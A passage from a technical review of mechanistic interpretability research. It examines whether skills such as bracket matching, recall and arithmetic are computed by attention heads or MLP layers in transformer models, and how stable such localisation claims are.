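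Rai and colleagues used the logit lens to see which of the four tokens each head and neuron promoted most. In CodeLlama-7b, a single head in layer 30 promoted the right token most almost every time, while the whole model averaged 96% accuracy. No neuron in any of the models reached 70% accuracy on more than two of the four cases.

A neuron can only add one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a positive or negative number. One CodeLlama neuron has an average multiplier of −1.04 when one parenthesis is needed and 1.29 when four are needed, so it promotes the right token in both cases. But its vector points towards the tokens for both three and four parentheses, so it can't promote one without also promoting the other.

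In GPT-2 XL, amplifying five heads raised accuracy with three parentheses from 0% to 100%, while amplifying 60 neurons had no effect. Rai and colleagues conclude that the model already contained reliable components but that less reliable ones outweighed them. The comparison between layer types favors the heads, because five heads are 0.4% of the model's heads, whereas 60 neurons are 0.08% of its neurons, and a head can write in 64 directions while a neuron writes in one. Amplifying larger groups of neurons would be a better test of the MLP layers.

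The logit lens also measures only direct contributions to the prediction, so a late head could be copying a count that earlier MLP layers computed. In GPT-2 Medium, amplifying ten reliable heads raised accuracy with four parentheses to nearly 100%. Also amplifying five heads that only pass on intermediate information cut it to 4%, so the heads that give the right answer depend on others upstream.

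### Heads that recall items from the context

The circuits traced for in-context recall look much like the induction circuit. The attention-only model of Wang and colleagues has two heads that attend to the previous token and, in the next layer, two induction heads. One induction head matters more than the other for patterns common in code, such as repeated punctuation and special characters.

In a sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a variant circuit that tracks the type of a variable. Suppose a program contains the line `current = set()` and later uses `current` again. The model must continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string. A head in layer 4 copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. When the name reappears, a head in layer 6 matches it to that copy and copies the type to the last position. The circuit as described uses two heads and no MLP neurons, but Gao and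 colleagues consider it only partly understood.

In larger models, researchers often use the term "retrieval heads" for heads that find an item far back in the context and bring it to the current position. The ablations by Bick and colleagues showed that a few such heads can account for much of a model's recall performance. Yet little of a model's attention goes to matching repeated tokens. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B attended, excluding attention sinks. Only 1.7% of the attention went to the token after the previous occurrence of the current one, which is where an induction head attends, compared with 8.1% to the immediately preceding token and 18.1% to tokens two to eight places back.

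These shares are averages over all heads and over ordinary text, where most positions have nothing useful to look up. A head can be inactive nearly all the time and still be essential when a name is repeated. The census therefore shows how rarely this kind of matching happens, but it doesn't measure how much the model's predictions depend on it.

The role of MLP layers in recall is less clear. The best traced example is the string-closing circuit, where MLP neurons provide both the signal that attention searches for and the information it copies. MLP layers may play a similar role in large models when an item consists of several tokens. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* found that an early MLP layer helps assemble words, but did not test recall.

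The gap exists partly because many searches leave out MLP layers. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) takes as established that attention routes information and MLP layers store it, so it examines only attention heads. Rai and colleagues also traced circuits for parentheses as a comparison for their own method, but kept all MLP layers in place because searching them would have taken too much compute. Such searches can identify only attention heads, even if MLP layers also contribute.

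### A sum with a carry

The answer to an addition problem is usually not in the context, so a model can't solve it just by finding and copying. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) traces how a model with one attention layer of three heads and one MLP layer adds five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer in normal order, highest digit first, so it has to work out carries from the lower digits in advance.

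Take 54321 + 77779 = 132100. To produce each of the middle digits, the three heads attend to three neighbouring columns of the sum:

| Answer digit | First head | Second head | Third head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands | Tens: 2 + 7 = 9, no carry | Hundreds: 3 + 7 = 10, carry | Thousands: 4 + 7 = 11, keep 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Hundreds | Units: 1 + 9 = 10, carry | Tens: 2 + 7 = 9, passes on a carry | Hundreds: 3 + 7 = 10, keep 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

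The MLP layer then combines the three results. The first head's result has two possible values (carry or no carry), the second's has three (carry, no carry or a sum of exactly 9) and the third's has ten (one for each digit), which makes 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations. Quirke and Barez propose that the MLP layer has memorised the right digit for each combination, but they say they have not proved this.

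They credit the heads with detecting the carries, but the heads may only gather the digits from which the MLP layer computes the carries. With fixed attention weights a head is linear, so its output changes by the same amount whether a digit takes the total from 8 to 9 or from 9 to 10, even though only the second change produces a carry.

*Assign and Add* (2026) supports this reading in a model that adds numbers modulo a fixed value, with some numbers given as variables. Attention fetches the two numbers, and the input to the second MLP layer closely matches the plain sum of their value vectors. Linear probes indicate that this MLP layer is critical for computing the answer.

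Quirke and Barez tested part of their account with ablations. On sums without carries, replacing the third head's output with its average raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7. Doing the same to either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08, as expected if those heads handle carries. They left ablating the MLP layer for future work.

The traced procedure also explains why the model had a high loss on sums like 00445 + 00555 = 001000, where the carry starts in the units and has to pass through two columns that each add up to 9. The heads that produce the thousands digit attend only as far back as the tens, so they don't detect the carry, and following the published steps gives 000000.

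### Longer carries and more layers

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, overcame this failure by adding layers and training on more sums with long carries. Of their 46 small models, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million questions. They describe each column as 1 if it certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly doesn't, and U (uncertain) if its digits add up to 9. The following rule combines a column X with a lower column Y:

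combined(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

In 555 + 448 = 1003, the hundreds and tens are both U because 5 + 4 = 9. The units are 1 because 5 + 8 = 13. Combining the hundreds with the tens gives U, and combining that with the units gives 1. The model can therefore work out that the answer starts with a 1 before it writes anything.

In their worked example with five-digit numbers, Quirke and colleagues assign some of these combining steps to single attention heads. MLP layers at the answer positions then add the result to the digit. This division is uncertain because they examined the heads' outputs closely but had no matching tool for the MLP layers. The evidence for the last step is better. In their tests, the MLP layers switched abruptly from one answer digit to the next in response to the carry. Changing only the deciding carry inside the model also flipped only the answer digit it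 should have affected.

The traced circuit accounts for most of the addition. In a model that adds five-digit numbers, Quirke and colleagues kept 48 of 152 parts, each a head or MLP layer at one position, and replaced the outputs of the rest. The model kept 94% of its accuracy when the replacements were averages and 62% when they were resampled outputs. When they kept 48 random parts instead and replaced the rest with averages, the model kept none of its accuracy.

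For models that both add and subtract, the first version of the circuit was incomplete. In an eight-digit model, it kept only 19% of the accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The search had missed heads that can compensate for each other, because removing any one of them did little harm. In a six-digit model with the same problem, restoring about ten parts brought subtraction back to at least 94%.

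Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, distinguished between deciding where a carry goes and adding it. The two-layer models add three-digit numbers and produce all three answer digits at once. Each position can attend to every other position, including later ones. Kruthoff zeroed either the more important head in the second layer or the final MLP layer. The table gives accuracy on the first and second answer digits, averaged over six models that all had perfect accuracy before the change.

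| Carry needed | Without the head | Without the final MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 52% / 31% | 90% / 95% |
| Into the first digit only | 100% / 49% | 14% / 99% |
| Into the second digit only | 58% / 100% | 89% / 10% |
| Into both digits | 100% / 100% | 14% / 1% |

Almost all the wrong digits were off by exactly one. Without the MLP layer, the models failed to add carries, while without the head they often added carries where none belonged. Kruthoff concludes that attention determines where a carry is needed and the MLP layer adds it.

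The second half of this conclusion is well supported, but "decides" may overstate the head's role. The first layer had already separated columns that reach 10 from those that don't, so the head may only move that information to the right answer digit. Zeroing the head could also have created a false carry signal, and the results without the head varied greatly between models.

### Arithmetic neurons in large language models

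Large models often read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't gather its digits from separate positions. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced arithmetic in four ordinary language models, focusing on Llama-3-8B. They patched attention heads and MLP layers between different arithmetic problems, such as 226 − 68 and 21 + 17.

Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied information from one number or from the operator to the last position. The first MLP layer processed the numbers and the operator at their own positions, and the MLP layers in the second half of the model built up the answer at the last position. Probes could read the answer reliably only at that position, from layer 16 onwards. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for these later MLP layers to build the answer.

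Each of these neurons follows a simple rule. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to particular ranges of one operand. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each raise the score of 158 slightly, which together makes it the top answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, and could match 91% of the most important neurons to a rule of this kind. When they disabled all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%.

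They report that the circuit explains 96% of the model's performance, using this measure:

faithfulness = (circuit − nothing) / (full model − nothing)

Each term is the score of the right answer divided by the highest score of any token, and "nothing" means that averages replace every component. A faithfulness of 96% does not mean that the circuit gets 96% of the sums right. If the circuit gives the right answer a score of 19.8 and a wrong one 20, and the value for "nothing" is 0.5, the faithfulness is (0.99 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 98%, although the circuit answers wrongly. The test also used only sums that the full model could solve.

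Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, restricted Llama-3-8B so that information about the particular numbers in a problem could reach the last token in only two of its 32 layers. In the first 15 layers, they replaced what each token had gathered from the others with an average over different problems. In the last 15, they let the last token attend only to itself and to a marker at the start of the input. Of the problems the full model could solve, the restricted model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions, 85.4% of the two-number additions and 71.0% of the multiplications.

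So the model can gather the numbers very briefly and do the rest of the work at one position. This fits a division in which attention fetches the numbers and MLP layers calculate, but does not prove it, because attention heads still run in the last 15 layers. Huben and Morris used heads that choose between their own position and a constant token to imitate MLP neurons, and blocking attention to the start marker ruined performance. The evidence that the MLP layers do the calculating comes mainly from the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified.

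Experiments by Rai and colleagues also suggest that attention plays some role in the last step. When they amplified 30 of Pythia-6.9B's attention heads that directly favoured the right answers, the model's multiplication accuracy rose from 14% to 35%. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 74% to 80%.

In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found that the MLP neurons are more organized than a bag of heuristics implies. They identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, even in models that read three-digit numbers as one token. In one example, while a model was computing 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of its units neurons with their activity from 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer changed to 573.

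The intervention often failed, though. In Llama-3-8B, it changed only the intended digit in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, it did so in 15% to 33.5% of additions, depending on the digit. The main tests also left out sums with carries, in which the digits depend on one another, although Baeumel and colleagues report that such sums use the same mechanisms.

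Baeumel and colleagues assigned about 60% of the MLP neurons per layer in Llama-3-8B to a digit group, while Nikankin and colleagues needed only 1.5%. The selection methods probably explain much of the difference. Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, whereas Baeumel and colleagues first chose neurons whose activity distinguished between digit sums. A neuron can respond to a digit without much effect on the result.

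The two accounts may also overlap. A neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with the hundreds and tens digits, and one for even numbers helps with the units digit. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary, Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a similar split between a pathway that estimates the size of the result and another that works out its last digit.

### When attention does more than gather

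*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual summary of such findings, that attention heads gather information and MLP layers process it. Whether attention also does some of the processing is an open question.

In several circuits, attention heads do more than copy information. A head in the sparse bracket counter applies the threshold, and heads in the small addition models appear to resolve uncertain carries. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes another possible case, in a language model that has to end a sentence at a requested length. Three heads in layer 18 attend to the token that names the unit of length. One contributes most early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end. Their output changes with the distance left to go, so they do more than copy a fixed instruction. However,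 earlier layers might have computed the distance and passed it to these heads in their queries.

Whether attention or MLP layers do the calculation seems to depend on the task. In recall and bracket matching, the answer is often a token in the context or follows directly from one, so choosing where to attend nearly determines the answer. Addition requires most of its computation after the model has found the two numbers, and every traced addition circuit relies on MLP layers for at least part of it. But the clearest exceptions come from small or sparse models, and the best evidence that MLP layers do the calculation in large models comes only from arithmetic. Tracing a nested-bracket circuit through both heads and neurons in a large ordinary model would help separate the effect of the task from that of the model.

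## Whether the location holds when the architecture, seed or method changes

A skill can move when researchers change a part of the model that seems mostly unrelated to it. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, changed only the MLP layer of a small transformer, and attention learned to do more of the computation. Other studies varied the random seed, the inputs or the measurement method, and found that some locations are much less stable than others.

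### Sparse MLP layers shift work to attention

Some large language models replace the dense MLP layer with a mixture of experts, several smaller MLPs (the experts) and a router that sends each token to one or a few of them. Smithline and Mascioli compared four designs in transformers with a single block: a dense MLP layer, a gated one, a mixture of four experts and a mixture of four gated experts. All four had the same total number of MLP weights to within 2%, but the router in the mixtures sent each token to only one expert, so each token could use only about a quarter of those weights.

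The models learned three tasks. One was adding 7 to a three-digit number with the digits reversed, so that 593 enters as 3 9 5 and the answer is 0 0 6 0. Another was adding two numbers modulo 113. In the counting task, the model had to state how often each of ten tokens occurred in the input. Smithline and Mascioli trained five models per design, then zeroed the output of one layer at a time. These are the average accuracies in percent:

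| MLP design | Adding 7, no attention | Adding 7, no MLP | Modular addition, no MLP | Counting, no MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 32.3 | 11.9 | 1.3 | 11.5 |
| Gated | 30.7 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 9.8 |
| Mixture of experts | 16.8 | 44.3 | 7.5 | 12.0 |
| Gated mixture | 21.8 | 41.7 | 2.6 | 10.5 |

When adding 7, the mixture and dense models both got every digit right when intact. With attention alone, accuracy was 44% in the mixture models but only 12% in the dense ones. Gating did not produce a similar difference.

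The dense models' score of 32.3% without attention is no evidence that their MLP layer can do any of the task alone, because constant guessing gets the same score. Without attention to bring in the input digits, a model can only guess. A constant guess is right 10% of the time for each of the three lower digits. Guessing 0 for the leading digit is right 99.3% of the time, because only the numbers from 993 to 999 produce a fourth digit. The average over the four digits is 32.3%.

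The 44.3% needs a similar check, because copying the input digits and writing 0 for the leading digit would score 55.6%. But copying always gets the units digit wrong, since adding 7 changes it, and attention in the mixture models was right 38% to 56% of the time at each digit position, so it had learned some arithmetic. This is plausible because adding 7 to a single digit is a fixed list of ten pairs, which a value matrix can store.

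Modular addition depends on the combination of two numbers, and attention alone scored below 8% in every design. The dense average for this task includes two models, out of five, that did not master it in the training time allowed. In a larger run with 20 seeds per design, all the mixture models learned modular addition, but only 12 of the dense models did.

To explain the shift towards attention, Smithline and Mascioli trained further models to add 7 and again removed the MLP layer:

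| MLP layer | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|
| Dense, 256 neurons | 11.9 ± 3.6 |
| Dense, 64 neurons | 23.7 ± 5.3 |
| Four experts of 64 neurons, trained router | 44.3 ± 12.5 |
| Four experts of 64 neurons, frozen random router | 49.1 ± 9.5 |
| Four experts of 64 neurons, two experts per token | 18.7 |

Shrinking the dense layer to the size of one expert accounts for 12 of the 32 points between the dense and mixture models. Most of the rest appears when different tokens go to different experts, even if the router stays frozen at its random starting weights. Smithline and Mascioli conclude that the router doesn't have to learn anything for the shift to happen. This is reasonable, since the frozen router scores 4.8 points higher than the learned one with a standard error of about seven, but learned routing could still have a modest effect.

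How large the shift is also depends on how the models are matched for size. When Smithline and Mascioli made each gated expert as wide as the whole gated layer, which quadrupled the number of MLP weights, accuracy without the MLP layer fell from 41.7% to 18.3%.

The mixture models don't need trained attention to add 7 either. All four designs learned the task perfectly with attention frozen at random values, and also with the MLP layer frozen. By the freezing test, then, the skill sits in neither layer type in any of the designs.

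Different methods gave different results for the same models. In the counting task, removing the MLP layer affected all four designs similarly, leaving accuracy at 10% to 12%, so none of them can finish the count without it. The designs differ, however, in how much of the counting happens in attention. A linear probe could read the count directly after attention with 76% accuracy in the dense models, 90% in the mixtures and only 28% in the gated models.

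In the addition task, the MLP layer contributed about 60% of the correct digit's score at the tens position. But swapping the MLP layer's output between two inputs changed the answer in only about 10% of cases, while swapping attention's output changed it in about half. A layer can therefore add a lot to the right answer's score without carrying the information that distinguishes the right answer from the alternatives.

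Gating made periodic structure harder to see in individual neurons. In dense models trained on modular addition, neurons tend to respond periodically to the sum. On average, 34% of the variation in a neuron's response was at its strongest frequency, compared with 17% in gated models. But along the direction in which the gated layer's activity varied most, the figure was 49%, slightly higher than for the same measurement in dense models, so the periodic structure was still present but spread over many neurons. A search for arithmetic neurons could therefore underestimate the role of gated MLP layers, which the Llama models use.

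### Different attention patterns for the same brackets

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how much one component reveals about a model's solution. They studied k-Dyck strings with limited nesting depth, using proofs and training runs.

Their main theorem concerns two-layer models whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under some technical conditions, such a model can make the best predictions at every length only if matched brackets cancel out in the second attention layer. In `([]`, for example, the contributions of `[` and `]` must add up to zero. This leaves the contribution of `(`, the bracket that the next closing bracket must match.

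Many attention patterns satisfy this condition. Wen and colleagues prove that a model can solve the task even if its attention puts equal weight on every token. After the cancellation, only the open brackets are left in the average. If every combination of type and depth has its own direction, an MLP can pick out the bracket at the current depth. This MLP has six layers, which is unusual, but the construction shows that an MLP can find the matching bracket, which attention does in the solution of Yao and colleagues.

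Another theorem shows that setting different weights to zero in a large enough random transformer can almost always produce two models that do different things but share any chosen weight matrix. Inspecting a single matrix is therefore not generally enough to identify what a model computes. Both theorems describe weights that could exist and do not establish which solutions training finds.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. On one test string, the average squared difference between the attention patterns of models from 40 random initializations was 2.20 with position embeddings and 2.27 without, compared with 2.85 for completely random patterns. The models of Ebrahimi and colleagues had concentrated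 attention on the last open bracket, but most of Wen and colleagues' models did not, even though both studies used a start symbol. Models with uniform attention reached over 99% accuracy.

When Wen and colleagues forced the first layer to pass on only type and depth, the difference between seeds fell to 0.24. Models trained from different seeds can therefore match closely if the architecture allows few solutions, but this may not hold for ordinary models.

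On longer strings of 400 to 500 brackets, models whose matched brackets came closer to cancelling tended to be more accurate, and a training penalty that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy. These experiments compare attention patterns rather than the work done by each layer type, so they do not show that bracket matching moves between attention and MLP layers when the seed changes.

### Locating a fact and editing it

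In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether the best way to change a stored fact is to edit the component that stores it. They used 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters. They located each fact by adding noise to the subject of a prompt, restoring the original MLP outputs in a few neighbouring layers, and measuring how much of the correct answer's probability returned. They then edited one MLP layer at a time, at different depths, to make the model give a false answer.

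The location of a fact barely predicted where editing it worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the location results raised this to 94.8%. This is partly because edits were on average over 96% successful at every layer tested except the last, so there was little to predict. But location also added at most about three percentage points to the explained variance with other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact.

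Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. Many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. A successful edit then shows that a layer can control the answer, but not that it stored the original fact.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, reached a similar conclusion about attention heads and truthful answers. In a model with seven billion parameters, they used probes to select 16 of the 1,024 heads. A simple edit made answers more truthful at these heads than at random ones, but the edit used the same activations as the probes, so it suited the heads that the probes had picked. When Wang and Veitch instead trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often worked just as well. Of 24 single heads chosen at random, five were enough on their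 own, and none of the five had scored well with the probes.

The same caution applies to procedures. When Rai and colleagues amplified certain heads, GPT-2 XL closed its parentheses correctly, which shows that those heads can control the answer but not that they normally compute it. However, the finding that location hardly matters for editing may not carry over to procedures. To replace a fact, an edit only has to produce one fixed answer, which almost any layer can do. Repairing a faulty carry requires different answers for different sums, so the edited layer needs access to the right digits. Location could therefore be a better guide for editing procedures than for editing facts, but neither of these studies tested this.

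### Several circuits for one behaviour

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that even small networks can contain several circuits that each reproduce a behaviour without error, and that a single circuit can fit several interpretations. Later studies have found similar results in language models.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in GPT-2 that complete the sentences about Mary and John. They treated the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between heads, MLP layers, input and output. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each completed every sentence correctly with all other connections set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both circuits. Twenty circuits found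 this way had just 11 connections in common.

These counts exaggerate the differences between the circuits, because connections shared by all the circuits account for much of the accuracy. When Chen and colleagues kept only an 11-connection core, accuracy was still over 90%. Three connections alone gave 86.7%. They form a path from the input through the first MLP layer and an attention head in layer 10 to the output, so even this small circuit uses both layer types.

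Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two cut it to about 31%, so ablating them one at a time would not show that any of them matters.

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are all active when the model runs normally, but their figures give some reason to doubt this. Removing the first circuit leaves over 90% of the second one's connections intact, yet the model then picks the right name only 46% of the time. The second circuit may depend on the few connections it shares with the first, or it may work only when the rest of the model is switched off.

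In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied in-context copying, where a model that has read A B C D and later sees A B C should continue with D. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using words of different frequencies. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, two circuits found with words from the same frequency range shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections. With words from different ranges, the overlap was 36.6%.

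Despite these differences, the circuits appear to do the same thing. Connections found for only one frequency range still improved copying in the other ranges, by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. A core shared by most ranges kept at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy in all but the smallest model. The method did detect real differences in small models that Bayat Makou and colleagues trained to switch between copying from the context and recalling memorised pairs.

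Attention accounted for 75% to 93% of the connections specific to one frequency range, but the induction circuit was almost entirely in the part common to all ranges. So for copying, the claim that the skill depends on a pair of attention heads is much more stable than a full list of connections.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested all 4,096 subsets of groups of 12 MLP neurons. One question required three small language models to identify Simba as the main character of *The Lion King*, then get from Simba to the answer, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the main character made the models prefer Simba. Across a set of such questions, copying the full group changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own.

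Yavuz also found a group of neurons whose importance depended on the type of ablation. For questions about capital cities, zeroing 12 neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while replacing their values with those from other questions had almost no effect. Their activity was nearly the same for every question, so zeroing removed a constant that the model relied on rather than information about a particular capital. The usual comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this, because zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing.

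### A core shared by separately trained models

Models that differ in their heads and neurons might still represent a task in the same way. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looks for this common structure in the vector h that a model carries at a given layer. The method finds directions along which h varies a lot and to which the output is sensitive. A projection P onto these directions splits the vector in two:

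h = Ph + (h − Ph)

The directions form a core if the model still works when it keeps only Ph and fails when it keeps only h − Ph.

Schiffman trained three one-layer models from different seeds on sequences of four states, in which each state determines the probabilities of the next. Each model had a core that used three of its 64 dimensions. The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, but after a linear transformation their contents had a correlation of about 0.99. The task explains some of this agreement. A model has to tell four states apart, and four points span at most three dimensions, so accurate models are likely to end up with similar cores.

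In six language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, a single direction in the models' activity largely controlled whether verbs were singular or plural. Changing the activity along that direction led GPT-2 Medium to write "all men is created equal".

Three models that learned addition modulo 53 all represented numbers as rotations, but used different sets of frequencies. Their cores also changed during training, growing from about 15 to 50 dimensions as training continued under weight decay. The number of dimensions needed to do the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed to make the models fail rose sharply. An ablation that disables a skill soon after the model learns it might therefore have little effect later, even if the model still uses the same procedure.

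A core belongs to a subspace rather than to a component. After one block, leaving out normalisation, the core's contents are:

Ph = P(embedding) + P(attention output) + P(MLP output)

All three terms can contribute to the core, so finding it shows at what depth the model has the information, but not whether attention or MLP layers computed it. Measuring the terms separately would be one way to find out. Schiffman's ablations don't show this because they remove the whole subspace, regardless of which layers wrote to it.

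Many different circuits can therefore share an invariant core, because different sets of connections can write the same information into the same subspace. A core at one position may also be only part of the mechanism. For the sentences about Mary and John, removing a core at the last token did little damage. Performance fell close to chance only when Schiffman also removed a second core at the repeated name.

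If two models store the same information in different directions, a layer moved from one to the other will at first read the wrong directions. A partial transfer may therefore fail even when the moved layer contains the skill.

### What a sound localisation claim must state

Smithline and Mascioli trained one-block transformers, each with a dense MLP layer of 256 neurons, to add 7 to three-digit numbers. Zeroing the MLP layer lowered average accuracy over five seeds from 100% to 11.9%. This is a more precise claim than "addition sits in the MLP layer", which is too vague to test.

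A claim about where a skill sits has to name both the model and the task. With a mixture of experts, the remaining accuracy would be 44.3% instead, and with modular addition it would be close to zero in either design. The claim should also specify the input length, since bracket models that agree on short strings can differ on long ones. It should include how long the model was trained as well, because redundancy can grow after the model has mastered the task.

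The claim also needs a definition of "sits in", because zeroing the MLP layer ruins addition in the dense models, but freezing it at random values does no harm. Anyone reporting an ablation should also say what replaced the original values, because zeros and values from other inputs can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did for the neurons in the capital-city questions.

A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For adding 7, constant guesses score 32.3%, so a model that keeps 32% of its accuracy may have no skill left. Claiming that particular heads or neurons are special also requires comparing them with the same number of random ones. If the evidence comes from an edit, the random components should get an edit that suits them equally well.

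Papers should report how many seeds learned the task as well as how many were run, because an average can hide two very different outcomes. When Smithline and Mascioli froze the gated MLP layer at random values, accuracy on modular addition was 58.5 ± 46.4%, so some models must have learned the task well while others failed.

Finally, the claim should say whether the experimenters tested attention and MLP layers jointly. Transferring either part of a bracket-trained model alone gave no benefit for recall, although the whole model helped greatly, and later layers can hide the effect of a single ablation by compensating for it. Smithline and Mascioli report no test with both layers removed, but their figures still set a lower limit on the interaction in the dense models:

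interaction = 100 − 32.3 − 11.9 + accuracy with both removed ≥ 55.8 points

The same calculation gives at least 38.9 points for the mixture of experts, so attention and the MLP layer work largely as a chain in both designs.
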